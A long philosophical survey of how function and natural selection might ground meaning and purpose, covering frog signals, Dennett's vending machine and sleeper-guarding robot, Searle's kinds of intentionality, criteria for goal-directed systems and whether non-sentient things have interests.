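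### What the frog's signal means

Philosophers who explain meaning by function mainly want to explain how mistakes are possible. Suppose a woman sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. If her mental symbol for cats meant whatever caused it, it would mean "cat or crumpled paper", and she would not have made a mistake. If the symbol means whatever its function is to respond to, she has made a mistake, because its function is to respond to cats and not to paper.

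This works only if the function is definite enough. When a small dark object moves past a frog, the frog's eye sends a signal to its brain and the frog snaps. If an experimenter tosses the frog a lead pellet, it will swallow that too. Bergman lists three plausible meanings for the frog's inner state: that there is a fly, that there is food, or that there is a small, dark, moving object. The frog is mistaken about the pellet on the first two meanings and right on the third.

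Sober's distinction between selection of and selection for does not settle the question, because detecting small, dark, moving things was how frogs got fed. In a similar example from Neander, a gene alters an antelope's haemoglobin so that its blood takes up more oxygen. The antelope can then move to higher ground, where it finds richer summer pasture and becomes healthier. Selection favoured the gene because of all these effects, so a theory of meaning has to specify which effect in such a chain matters.

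Millikan thinks a signal's meaning depends on the system that *uses* it. Snapping helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so on her account the signal means that there is food there. Neander thinks the meaning depends on the system that *produces* the signal. A frog's visual system cannot detect nutrients, so selection cannot have favoured it for responding to them. It responds to small, dark, moving things, so on Neander's account the signal means that something small, dark and moving is there. A frog that snaps at a pellet of that kind is then not mistaken, but frogs with certain kinds of brain damage do make mistakes, trying to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own legs.

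Paul Pietroski invented an animal called the kimu to test Millikan's theory. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them see red. Those kimu enjoy the sight, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state that red produces in a kimu's brain means that there are fewer snorf in that direction. But if somebody planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, these kimu would run towards it. Pietroski thinks it is much more natural to say that they see and like red, and that they may know nothing about snorf.

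Millikan accepts the consequence. She points out that nutritiousness cannot be seen, so if animals could represent only what their senses respond to, a tortoise could never think there was food ahead. Neander's theory gives the more natural answer about the kimu, but it applies only to perception, and she still has to explain how animals or people get from perception to thoughts about things they cannot perceive.

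The more useful description of the frog's signal depends on what one wants to explain. A neuroscientist predicting what will make the frog snap should describe the signal as a response to small, dark, moving things. A biologist explaining why frogs snap at all has to mention food. But usefulness does not settle what the signal really means, if it means exactly one thing. Philosophers have proposed many other solutions, but according to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus seems to be that none is convincing.

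### How much history settles

Dennett did not think the question about the frog had to have an answer. He held that if two interpretations of what a part is for fit the evidence equally well, no further fact makes one of them correct. Natural selection left no record of intentions that could settle the matter. It is useful to call the panda's bone a thumb, but there is no deeper sense in which it is really a thumb or a wrist bone.

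Dennett took the same view of human thoughts. Imagine a tribe with a word, "glug", for an invisible explosive gas sometimes found in their marshes. All the glug they have met is methane, but they know no chemistry. A visitor shows them acetylene, which is also an explosive gas made of hydrogen and carbon, and they call it glug. They have made a mistake if "glug" means methane, but not if it means any gas of this general kind. Dennett thought that nothing about the tribe settles which it means, so there is no fact for them or the visitor to discover.

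Even an explicit plan may not settle what a thing is for. Dennett imagines someone who tries to make a pocket watch and produces a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. We can insist that it is a watch because its maker meant it to be one, but this will not help us predict how people will use it.

Millikan agrees with Dennett that selection produced our minds, but thinks it left much less open to interpretation. Dennett interprets nature's designs from the intentional stance, whereas Millikan thinks the design stance is more basic, because what selection favoured is a matter of historical fact. On her view, when we attribute beliefs and desires, we are guessing at what selection produced. Biologists may never find out why some extinct animal had a crest, but there is still a fact about why it had one.

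Dennett's view draws heavily on the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that translators could give many of a speaker's words different meanings at once and still make sense of everything she said. Millikan replies that nothing like this can happen with natural selection, because it has no network of beliefs in which a change to one could be balanced by changes to the others.

She accepts some indeterminacy, but thinks it is local. The size and shape of a peacock's tail are a compromise between flying and attracting a mate, so no single function explains them. A man who has confused identical twins may have a thought that is not definitely about either. She rules out "small dark speck" as the meaning of the frog's signal, because being small and dark is not what makes a fly useful to a frog. But she admits it is vague whether the signal means a fly, nutrition or particular proteins.

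Millikan has the better case about hearts and eyes, since a long history of selection leaves little doubt about what they are for. Dennett's view is more plausible when the distinctions are very fine, as with methane and other gases, and Millikan's own remarks about the frog come close to it. It is unclear how far selection can fix the meaning of human thoughts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most serious objection to theories like Millikan's is that they may not explain our most sophisticated concepts, such as democracy or quarks. Quarks are everywhere, so no ancestor could have gained an advantage by detecting where they were. Millikan allows learning as well as evolution to give states their functions, but nobody has yet shown in detail how to extend the explanation from signals about food to thoughts about physics.

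### A vending machine in Panama

If function determines meaning, the meaning of a state can change while the state stays the same. Dennett illustrated this with a soft-drink machine built to accept American quarters. When somebody puts in a quarter, the machine goes into a certain internal state and accepts the coin. Sometimes it accepts a worthless metal disc, and we say it has made a mistake.

The machine's owner then ships it to Panama. Panama's quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 have different designs from American quarters but the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal, so a standard machine cannot distinguish them. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but accepting a quarter-balboa, which was a mistake in the United States, is now correct, and accepting an American quarter is now a mistake.

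Dennett thought the reason the machine was there determined when its state changed meaning. If the local drinks company chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, the first one it accepts already counts as a success. If it arrived by accident, the first one it accepts means nothing, and its state gains a new meaning only when somebody finds a use for the machine.

Hardly anyone objects to this account of a vending machine, but philosophers disagree about whether it also applies to people. Dennett imagines taking a man called Jones to a planet that has schmorses instead of horses. Only a trained biologist with special equipment can tell the two apart. Jones sees a schmorse through a window. Does he wrongly believe that he is seeing a horse, or rightly believe that he is seeing a schmorse? Dennett's opponents, including Fodor and the philosopher John Searle, think there is a fact about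 what Jones believes, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks we can only choose the most useful interpretation, as we do with the machine.

The vending machine shows that what a state means can depend on things outside it, but not that the meaning is ever indeterminate. The philosopher Tyler Burge argued that the contents of people's thoughts depend on their surroundings, but he assumed that there is a fact about what those contents are. Dennett needed another argument to show that the contents of people's thoughts can be indeterminate.

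### A robot to guard a sleeper

Dennett asks the reader to imagine wanting to see the twenty-fifth century. The only way to get there is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401, and the capsule needs power and protection for more than 400 years. A fixed installation could not be moved if somebody wanted to build a motorway through it, so the sleeper puts the capsule inside a giant robot that can move.

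The robot has to find energy and avoid danger without help. Other people may have had the same idea, so it may need to compete or cooperate with other robots. Its designers cannot foresee everything, so they let it make its own plans, learn from its mistakes and report on its own internal states. Some of its projects may last a century. Another robot might even persuade it to give up protecting the sleeper.

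Somebody who thinks that artefacts have only borrowed meaning has to say the same about this robot. It may seem to see and plan, but any meaning in its states comes from the people who built it to protect the sleeper. Dennett then points out that Richard Dawkins describes living things in much the same way, as "survival machines" for their genes. His argument has three premises:

1. However sophisticated an artefact is, its internal states have only the meaning that they borrow from the purposes of its makers or users.
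2. Natural selection designed people as survival machines for their genes, just as the engineers designed the robot to protect the sleeper.
3. People have nothing that would give their states another kind of meaning and that the robot lacks.

It follows that the meaning of human thoughts also comes from something else. Philosophers call such meaning *derived intentionality*, as opposed to *original intentionality*, which doesn't come from anything else.

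On this view, people can still want things that don't benefit their genes, just as the robot can acquire goals that conflict with its mission. People who use contraception, for example, need not be mistaken about their own wishes. Dennett thought that genes only benefit from the designs selection produces and did not design anybody themselves. He concluded that if anything has original intentionality, it is natural selection, which represents nothing. He found this satisfying because it traces derived intentionality back to a process that needs no intelligence.

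Someone who accepts the first premise can still reject the conclusion if they find a relevant difference between selection and engineers. They could also argue that if people have original intentionality even though selection designed them, then being designed doesn't prevent something from having it, and the robot might have it too.

### Whether selection has any meaning to lend

Searle divides talk of intentionality into three kinds. A thirsty man's desire for water has *intrinsic*, or original, intentionality. The French sentence "j'ai soif" means "I am thirsty" only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is *derived*. Someone who says his lawn is thirsty is speaking of *as-if* intentionality, which is not really intentionality, because the lawn wants nothing and only behaves a little as if it did.

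By this division, natural selection belongs with the lawn. The robot's engineers really want to protect the sleeper, so the robot can derive its purposes from theirs. Selection wants nothing, so nothing can derive a purpose from it. This is a serious objection to Dennett's second premise. Dennett anticipated it and answered that selection's purposes are as real as ours, because it favours a design for one reason and not another. But the toy that sorts marbles also favours some for one reason and not another, and it has no meaning to give them.

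Searle's division does not explain what makes a man's thirst intrinsically about water. Searle says brains have the causal powers to produce such states, but does not say which powers these are. Dennett suspected that people believe in intrinsic meaning mainly because they feel they know directly what they mean. This feeling is not good evidence, because Jones would feel equally sure of what he meant whether his thought was about horses or schmorses.

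Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, questions whether biology supports Dennett's view that our intentionality derives from natural selection. For that view to hold, selection must at least help to explain why we have intentionality. Sober has argued that selection cannot explain why an individual has a trait. Suppose a mutation gives an animal a useful trait, her brother lacks it and dies, and she passes it on to her daughter. The daughter has the trait because the mutation occurred and she inherited it, and she would have it even if her uncle had lived.

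Neander replies that selection matters when it acts repeatedly. It makes a useful trait common, which gives later mutations many more chances to build on that trait. Deeper eye pits, for example, arose among animals that already had shallow ones. Nanay himself has argued elsewhere that selection can explain individuals' traits when resources are limited. He also allows that Dennett needs to explain only why intentionality is common among human beings, and Sober does not deny that selection can explain how common a trait is. The objection therefore does little to weaken Dennett's position.

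Nanay also objects that one thing can partly explain another without the second being derived from the first. His shirt is white partly because he didn't spill coffee on it that morning, but nobody would say its colour is derived from his carefulness. The link between an artefact and its designer is much closer. If somebody designs a corkscrew to open bottles, that is enough to explain why opening bottles is its function.

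Nanay argues that selection cannot explain functions in the same way. Selection favoured ancestral hearts because they pumped blood, but this gives a living person's heart the function of pumping only if it is the same type of part. Biologists cannot identify hearts by shape, because a fish's heart looks very different from a crocodile's and some hearts are deformed. They cannot rely on common descent alone either, because an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's front leg descend from the same limb but are different types of part. If they sort parts by function, the explanation is circular, because it relies on the functions it is meant to explain.

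Neander and the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg answered this charge of circularity in 2012. A biologist can trace a line of inherited parts back and divide it wherever selection for some effect began or ended. In the eagle's case, she would divide the line where selection for flying began. The line of eyes needs no division, because selection for seeing never stopped. She doesn't have to know beforehand what type of part she is looking at. This seems to be a good answer. Without one, Nanay's objection would threaten every selected-effects account of function, including Millikan's.

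His point about the shirt still holds. A history of selection can give a state its function without lending it any meaning. Foss (1994), in *On the evolution of intentionality as seen from the intentional stance*, accepts that our capacity for meaning evolved but argues that we are still what Dennett called "Unmeant Meaners", beings whose thoughts have meaning although nobody meant anything by us. One can accept that meaning has a natural origin and still deny that it is borrowed, just as a woman's height is her own even though it comes partly from her parents' genes.

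Most philosophers who explain meaning by selection are trying to explain original intentionality. Functions interest them because functions can arise without anyone thinking. If they are right, Dennett correctly describes where meaning came from but gives it the wrong name.

### What the robot learns

Dretske did not think selection was enough, because it seemed to leave meanings too indefinite. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down towards mud with little oxygen, where they can live. If somebody holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. Perhaps their magnets have wrongly indicated where there is little oxygen, or correctly indicated the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske thought nothing settles which, for a creature with only one way of finding what it needs. Even if it also used dim light as a guide, one could still say that its inner state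 meant "magnetic north or dim light".

An animal that keeps learning, by contrast, may come to recognise a predator by its outline, its smell, its footprints or another animal's alarm call, and there is no limit to the signs it could add. No fixed list of signs covers everything its inner state responds to, so Dretske thought we should say the state is about the predator.

Barry Loewer objected to this proposal on the grounds that an animal learns only a limited number of signs before it dies, so there is a complete list of them. Fodor asked when learning stops and the meaning becomes fixed, since nothing marks the moment. Dretske's account also left no room for innate beliefs or concepts. He accepted this at the time, but later required learning only for the kind of meaning that explains behaviour, not for meaning in general.

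Dretske told Dennett that an artefact like the robot could acquire original intentionality by learning, but could not have it when it was created. Suppose the robot learns in its second century that a certain ground vibration comes shortly before a landslide, a connection its engineers never thought of. After that, one of its internal states indicates that a landslide is coming. The engineers gave the robot the ability to learn, but the state means what it does because of what happened to the robot. This is a good reason to doubt the first premise of Dennett's argument, that an artefact can have only the meaning its makers or users give it.

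Dennett objected to Dretske that if learning can give a state its own meaning, natural selection should be able to do the same for innate states, because it is also a process of trial and error. The objection helps Dretske's side at least as much as it hurts it. If trial and error during the robot's life can produce a meaning that nobody lent it, then trial and error over thousands of generations can do this for a newborn animal. Fodor's complaint that no whistle blows is not decisive either, because the panda's wrist bone has the function of gripping bamboo even though nobody can name the generation in which it acquired that function.

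## What would make a purpose genuine

A bacterium swims towards sugar and a root grows towards water, though presumably neither thinks. If they have purposes, something other than thought must make those purposes genuine. Philosophers have proposed several criteria for genuine purpose, and critics have answered each with a counterexample.

### A goal in mind

The strictest proposal is that a system has a purpose only if it represents some future state and the representation guides what it does. An engineer, for example, thinks of a bridge before it exists and plans how to build it. Even if the bridge falls down, her purpose was to build one that stood.

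The representation has to guide the action, not merely cause it. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope. The thought that he could let go unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. He has the goal in mind and his thought causes the result, but he does not drop the man on purpose.

Many processes in living things seem to pursue an end without representing one. Noble and Noble (2017), in *Was the Watchmaker Blind?*, give the example of the immune system. When an unfamiliar microbe invades, certain immune cells start mutating part of their antibody genes about a million times faster than normal, while the rest of their DNA stays almost unchanged. Cells whose antibodies fit the invader multiply, and the others die. The individual mutations are random, as far as anyone knows, and no cell foresees which antibody will work. Noble and Noble still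 call the process goal-directed, because they count any situation that an agent's actions lead to as a goal.

Someone who prefers the strict view can call the immune system teleonomic and keep "purpose" for minds, much as Mayr did with "purposive". This is consistent, but it implies that a tree has no more purpose of its own than a thermostat. Most other proposals try to find a difference between the tree and the thermostat.

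### Returning to the same state

The philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for purpose in behaviour. A system's behaviour is *plastic* if it can reach the same state by different routes or from different starting points, and *persistent* if it adjusts when something threatens to keep it from that state. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* gives the example of a mammal keeping its blood plasma at about 90 per cent water. If the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water and its muscles change how fast they release it, until the level returns to normal.

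A marble in a bowl also passes this test. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and it rolls back if pushed away. Nagel admitted that almost every process that restores an equilibrium shows persistence and plasticity, so defining a goal this way would not distinguish goal-directed processes from others that restore an equilibrium.

The biologist Daniel McShea accepts that the difference is one of degree. In his theory, a system behaves persistently and plastically because a larger surrounding structure, which he calls a field, directs it. A bacterium that strays while swimming towards food can correct its course because the food forms a gradient in the water around it. The bowl and gravity direct the marble in much the same way, but the marble is so simple that nobody is tempted to say it has a goal. In *A Functional Naturalism*, Nguyen quotes McShea as making goal-directedness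 depend on "the perceived complexity of the system", and objects that this leaves it up to us whether something has a purpose. Bedau raises a similar objection to the suggestion that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in its end state. There are surely species that nobody will ever discover, and they still have goals, while a marble does not gain a goal because someone cares where it comes to rest.

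Nagel tried to exclude the marble by adding further conditions. Bedau considers these and several variations on them, and finds a counterexample to each.

| Proposed extra condition | Bedau's counterexample |
|---|---|
| At least two independent factors govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because temperature changes its length |
| At least two independent factors restore the state | A steel pendulum above a magnet passes, because gravity and magnetism both pull it back |
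| The restoring factors are also coordinated | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds only to the blood |
| The disturbing and restoring factors are independent of each other | Most real regulators fail, because they match their response to the disturbance |
| The system's own structure links the two, as a governor does in a steam engine | The marble passes, because smashing the bowl would break the link |
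| The link between the two is not simple and direct | A sufficiently elaborate pendulum passes |

Bedau describes a pendulum that hangs from a balloon over an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The length of its rubber band depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge. This pendulum is very complicated, but it has no more of a goal than an ordinary one. He concludes that no amount of complexity will give a goal to something that lacks one.

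His examples do not quite establish this, because he adds the wrong kind of complexity. A thermostat has a sensor that can be wrong, so a candle held under it will make it turn off the heater in a cold room. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl has no such sensor. Perhaps a genuine goal requires a signal that can fail to match the state it normally indicates.

Some lifeless things have something like this too. About two billion years ago, a uranium deposit at Oklo, in what is now Gabon, became a natural nuclear reactor. Groundwater kept the reaction going by slowing the neutrons. When the rock grew too hot, the water boiled away and the reaction stopped until the rock cooled and the water returned. Draining the water would have stopped the reaction even in cold rock, much as the candle turns off the heater in a cold room. Yet nobody thinks the uranium was trying to stay cool, so Bedau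 may be right, but for better reasons than the ones he gives.

### What the responses have in common

Bennett's unity condition excludes marbles and reactors because one physical account covers everything they do. He imagines a sea animal that waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. This gets it food, but a single rule linking one stimulus to one movement describes all its behaviour, so there is no need to say that it wants food.

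No such rule covers the hungry fox. It hunts in situations that have only the chance of getting food in common, using movements that are alike only in that they tend to bring it food.

Animals make mistakes, so Bennett allows for error. A situation counts if, as far as the animal can tell, it resembles those in which the animal could get food. A movement counts if it would probably have brought food in such a situation. So a fox that digs at an empty burrow still counts as seeking food.

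The same method can help decide which goal an animal has. Suppose a monkey gives an alarm call when a leopard is nearby. It may want its companions to climb a tree, or it may want them to believe that there is a leopard. If it also calls when climbing wouldn't help but its companions could protect themselves another way, only the second description covers every case.

Dennett replied that what one theorist sees as a unifying concept may be, to another, inflated shorthand for "a mere disjunction of tropisms". This means a list of fixed responses to stimuli, such as "if it smells a rabbit it stalks, or if it hears a mouse it pounces". A long enough list could describe everything the fox does without mentioning food.

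An observer would predict different behaviour from the list than from the goal. Suppose she has seen an animal run, swim and climb for food, and it now finds food that it can reach only by digging. The list gives her no reason to expect it to dig. Bennett thinks she can expect this for either of two reasons. The animal may have inherited many separate mechanisms that survived because they brought food, or it may have learned what digging achieves. Dennett agreed, and said he could not yet see how this differed from his own view.

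Dennett and Bennett still disagreed about whether an observer needs to know an animal's evolutionary history. Dennett thought the observer could not attribute mistakes to the animal without it. Bennett describes an animal that snaps at flies and sometimes gets a piece of bark blown along by the wind. If it catches flies in several other ways and ignores every other chance to eat bark, then its goal is to eat flies, and it is mistaken about the bark. The observer learns this from what the animal does now, so the method would work even on a creature with no past, such as Swampman. Bennett's answer seems right for animals with varied enough behaviour, but it doesn't help with an animal that has only one way of dealing with flies.

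However, the unity condition concerns only behaviour, so Block's look-up machine could meet it. A chess program meets it more straightforwardly. It gives up a queen in one game and protects a pawn in another, and the moves may have nothing in common except that they help it win. Some philosophers doubt that winning is the program's own purpose, because nothing happens to the program if it loses.

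### Parts that produce one another

An organism has more at stake, since it dies if it stops doing the things that keep it alive. Kant saw this as the difference between organisms and artefacts. In a watch, each part is there for the sake of the others, but no wheel makes another wheel. A tree's leaves feed the wood that holds them up, and the tree grows by turning outside materials into more of itself. Kant called an organism like this a *natural purpose* and described it as both cause and effect of itself.

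Matteo Mossio, Alvaro Moreno and others have tried to turn this into a scientific account, known as the *organisational approach*. Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, explains its central idea, *closure of constraints*. A constraint channels a physical or chemical process without being altered by it while it happens, as an artery channels blood. An organism has to rebuild its constraints continually. A set of constraints is closed when each one depends on at least one other for its existence, and at least one other depends on it. For example, the heart needs the oxygen that the lungs take in, and the lungs need the blood that the heart pumps. The purpose of such a system is to keep itself in existence, and each part's function is what it contributes to this.

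A candle flame also seems to sustain itself. Its heat melts the wax, which rises up the wick, turns to vapour and burns. The hot gas rises and draws in fresh air. Moosavi notes in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests* that critics of accounts based on biological function have raised flames and hurricanes as problem cases.

Supporters of the organisational approach can reply that closure requires different parts that do different jobs and produce one another. The flame does not make the wick or the wax, and has no distinct organs. Kesić (2026), in *Unveiling Emergence and Holism in Biology*, reports a similar distinction between living systems and the regular currents that form in a layer of liquid heated from below. The reply excludes the flame but leaves open how different the parts must be. In a hurricane, the ring of storms around the eye and the outflow of air at the top are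 quite different and depend on each other.

The organisational approach also differs from the selected-effects account of function in what it counts as a defect. A goat born with only two legs is defective by the selected-effects standard, which is what selection favoured in its ancestors. But if the goat gets about successfully, it is no worse than any other by the organisational standard, which is whether its parts keep it alive.

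Cuciniello discusses an objection by the philosopher Thomas Teufel. If an organism as a whole produces its parts, and the parts then make up the organism, the whole at the end must be the same as the whole at the start. Otherwise one thing has simply caused another, as happens everywhere in nature. But an organism's materials constantly change, so it is unclear in what sense the whole stays the same. Cuciniello answers that the whole consists of the relations between the constraints, which can stay the same while the materials change. She concludes that the approach explains purpose in natural terms for an organism whose organisation is stable.

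She also thinks this success is limited, because it covers little more than physiology, the day-to-day work of staying alive. A tadpole has a closed organisation with gills and a tail, and then dismantles it. If its purpose is to maintain its organisation, it is hard to see why it should turn into a frog. Leonardo Bich and Derek Skillings reply that the tadpole is not aiming to become a frog, but maintains itself at every stage and regulates the changes that make up its development. Cuciniello doubts that this still explains purpose in natural terms, because it is no longer clear what stays the same while the organism maintains "itself". Tiago Rama also objects that an organism's needs at one stage do not explain why it moves on to the next.

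Reproduction causes a similar difficulty. Many Pacific salmon stop eating when they return to their native stream, spawn, and die. This behaviour does nothing to maintain the salmon. Cuciniello suggests treating the whole life cycle, including parents and offspring, as the system that maintains itself. This would help with the salmon, but the purpose would no longer belong to the individual fish.

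### An end that is good for something

Bedau thinks the marble has no goal because reaching the bottom of the bowl makes no difference to anyone's good. He tests this by imagining cases where the marble moves in the same way but somebody benefits. If an animal had an organ like a marble in a bowl that helped it keep its balance, the organ would have a function and be part of a goal-directed system. The same is true if people use a marble and bowl to check whether a surface is stable. Being part of a larger system is not enough by itself, because a solar system may contain many simple equilibria and still have no goals.

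Bedau needs to explain what it means for something to be good for a thing. In his sense, water is good for a plant because it promotes the plant's own interests, which do not depend on what anyone else wants from the plant. The plant can have these interests without caring about water. Water also keeps a whirlpool going in a draining bath, but it is not good for the whirlpool, which cannot be better or worse off. Bedau admits that explaining why plants have interests and whirlpools do not would require a theory of value, which he does not provide.

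Bedau's argument also threatens accounts of purpose based on natural selection. *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?* (1991) describes crystals that undergo selection. A clay crystal grows in layers, and new layers can copy flaws in the old ones. Pieces that break off may start new crystals with the same flaws. If a pattern of flaws makes crystals break up and regrow more quickly, it will become more common. The pattern has then been selected for, but it does the crystals no good, and Bedau thinks it has no purpose.

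Philosophers who explain functions by selection can add that the selected trait must belong to a living thing. This would exclude such crystals on the usual view that they are not alive, though Nguyen notes the irony that Bedau later defended a view of life that counts them as alive.

Nguyen argues that selection is not necessary for purpose either. He imagines the first living cell that biologists build entirely from non-living molecules, and calls it Eve. One part of Eve takes in materials and energy, and Eve would die without it. This part seems to have the function of feeding the cell, though Eve has no ancestors and no history of selection. Eve resembles Swampman, but biologists may well make such a cell. Nguyen reports that by 2016 one research team had most of the pieces but could not yet get the DNA to copy itself.

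One could object that the part has its function only because the biologists intended it to. Nguyen answers with the case of Alice, an expert who hits her head and then mixes up the functions of two parts, the one that feeds the cell and the one that stores information. She can still assemble the molecules correctly, so she builds an exact copy of Eve. The part that feeds Eve feeds the copy just as well, although Alice meant it to store information.

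This is a good argument that the function does not come from Alice, but it does not show that function depends on what is good for the cell. Cummins could say that the part's function is whatever it contributes to the cell's ability to keep going, without mentioning value. But his method assigns functions equally well to the parts of a storm, which Bedau wants to exclude.

Human purposes raise a different problem for Bedau. A man may set out to ruin himself and succeed, and ruin was still his purpose even though nobody benefits. Bedau's proposal is therefore more convincing for organs and plants than for people, who can have a purpose just by adopting it.

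### Judging organisms as if they had purposes

Kant thought organisms were natural purposes, but he denied that anyone could establish this as a fact about nature. In his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he discussed two principles that seem to conflict. One requires us to judge that all material things can arise through mechanical laws alone. The other requires us to judge that organisms cannot, and that we need the idea of purposes to understand them.

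If these were claims about the world, at least one would be false. Kant resolved this by treating both as *regulative*, meaning that they guide inquiry without stating how things are. A biologist can then use the idea of purpose to decide what needs a mechanical explanation. According to Robert Boyle, Harvey came to the circulation of the blood by asking why the valves in the veins are placed so that blood can flow only towards the heart. This question helped him find a mechanism that exists whether or not anyone planned it.

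Kant said it was absurd to hope for a Newton who could explain even a blade of grass by laws that no intention had ordered. Darwin made that hope look much less absurd. But one can reject Kant's prediction and still agree with him that biologists have to think of organisms as if they had purposes.

The philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe argues that Dennett's position is almost identical to Kant's. Dennett tries to explain beliefs and desires by design, and design by natural selection, which needs no mind. But he also takes the intentional stance towards selection when he asks what Mother Nature's reasons were. According to Ratcliffe, the stance is needed to make sense of the biology that was supposed to explain it, and Dennett never finds a way to do without it. On this reading, Dennett, like Kant, shows how we have to think about organisms, not that purposes exist in nature independently of our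 thinking. Ratcliffe concludes that Dennett's naturalism fails. He also doubts that anyone can explain intentionality by finding standards of right and wrong in biology.

The argument is strong against Dennett, who insisted to Ringen that biologists cannot say what selection favoured a trait for without treating selection as a mind. It is weaker against philosophers who accept Sober's causal account, because they can establish that selection favoured hearts for pumping without taking a stance towards anything. But they would still have to explain why a heart that does not pump is malfunctioning and not just unusual, so this part of Ratcliffe's doubt remains.

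### Five systems compared

The table applies the proposed marks to five examples. The last column records whether the end is good for the system itself.

| System | Foresees and represents a goal | Persistent and plastic | Responses unified only by a goal | Parts produce one another | End is good for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mousetrap | No | No | No | No | No, only for its user |
| Thermostat | No | Yes | No | No | No, only for its users |
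| Bacterium | No | Yes | Slightly | Yes | Yes, if a thing without feelings can benefit |
| Natural selection | No | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| Human engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs and then tumbles to face a new direction. It tumbles less often when the food around it is increasing, so one simple rule covers most of its movements. But it also makes enzymes to digest lactose when that sugar is available and glucose is scarce. Describing its behaviour in terms of food therefore links a few otherwise dissimilar responses, though far fewer than it would for a fox.

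Natural selection is sometimes persistent. It returns Hamilton's wasp mothers to 25 per cent sons whether they start above or below that figure, as the marble returns to the bottom of the bowl. No group as a whole benefits from this ratio, and each mother would do better if they both laid fewer sons.

Selection inside the immune system is more like Bedau's marble organ. It also works by variation and the survival of some variants, but it belongs to an animal that benefits from it. Variation and selection can therefore serve a purpose in some cases without serving one in every case. Noble and Noble attribute goals to whole populations as well as to organisms, while agreeing that evolution has no long-term goal. But a population can respond to its surroundings even if nothing is good for the population itself.

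The engineer meets every condition, but not always with respect to the same purpose. Her organs maintain one another, which may be why her heart has a purpose, but this does not explain why she wants a bridge. Her thought of the bridge explains that, and she has no such thought about most of what her heart does.

### Purposes and interests

If a tree has purposes of its own, it may also have interests. In environmental ethics, *biocentrists* hold that all living things have a good of their own, which people should take into account. *Sentientists* hold that only beings capable of suffering or enjoyment have interests. In the biocentrists' main argument, as Moosavi describes it, a tree's roots have the function of taking up water, so watering the tree is good for it and poisoning the roots is bad for it. On this view, something can be in the tree's interest even if the tree cannot care about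 anything.

Functions also make artefacts seem to have interests, though hardly anyone thinks a knife can be better off. A chef's knife has a curved blade so that it can rock on the board, and a dishwasher will blunt it, so people say that washing it by hand is good for it.

In *The good of non-sentient entities*, Basl and Sandler argue from synthetic organisms, which are both organisms and artefacts. They explain an organism's good by the ends for which selection shaped it. They see no reason to deny that an engineered bacterium has a good of this kind, and then no reason to deny it to ordinary artefacts, whose makers also selected the parts for what they do. They think the best solution to the puzzle is to accept that artefacts have a good of their own. Basl calls the belief that organisms have such a good but artefacts do not a "central dogma" of environmental ethics.

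Gary Varner replies that only natural selection gives a thing interests. Moosavi finds this arbitrary, since Varner doesn't explain why it should matter whether nature or a person did the selecting. Varner's view would also deny interests to an engineered bacterium that was otherwise identical to a natural one. And if natural selection were enough by itself, clay crystals could have interests.

Paul Taylor and Kenneth Goodpaster reply that a tree's ends are its own, whereas a knife's come from the people who made it and use it. This view is closer to what most people think. But the engineered bacterium's ends also came from people, and it seems as capable of being harmed as any other bacterium. Dennett's robot raises the same difficulty. Its makers gave it the goal of protecting the sleeper, but it may later acquire other goals.

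The organisational approach is a better way to make the distinction. An engineered bacterium rebuilds its own parts and dies if it stops, whatever its makers wanted, while a knife does nothing to keep itself in existence. But this doesn't settle the disagreement, because a sentientist can still ask why continuing to exist should be good for a thing that feels nothing.

Moosavi thinks the problem arises because biocentrists try to reduce functions to other facts, such as a history of selection, which artefacts can share. She prefers a version of the argument in which biological functions cannot be reduced in this way. This version avoids implying that knives have interests, but she acknowledges that it achieves less. Someone who doubts that anything is good for a tree will probably also doubt that trees have irreducible functions.

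Sentientists avoid all these difficulties. They can say that "good for the tree" is a figure of speech, or a way of expressing what we want for it. They can also accept that roots have the function of taking up water, and judge how well the roots work by that standard, as we judge a knife by how well it cuts. The knife example supports them because a knife can work well or badly without being better or worse off. Biocentrists can fairly answer that people can discover what makes a tree thrive, and that this doesn't depend on what anyone wants from the tree. Even if biocentrists are right that trees have interests, whether those interests matter morally is a further question.

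Bedau's proposal reverses the order of explanation in the biocentrists' argument. Bedau says that a plant has purposes partly because some things are good for it, while Basl and Sandler say that things are good for it because it has purposes. Bedau allows that both could be true, with purpose and value explained together, but then neither could be independent evidence for the other. If, as sentientists hold, only beings with feelings have interests, and a genuine purpose has to serve somebody's interests, then an undiscovered bacterium that benefits nobody has no genuine purposes. Bedau takes it as obvious that undiscovered organisms have goals, so he has to reject the sentientists' view.
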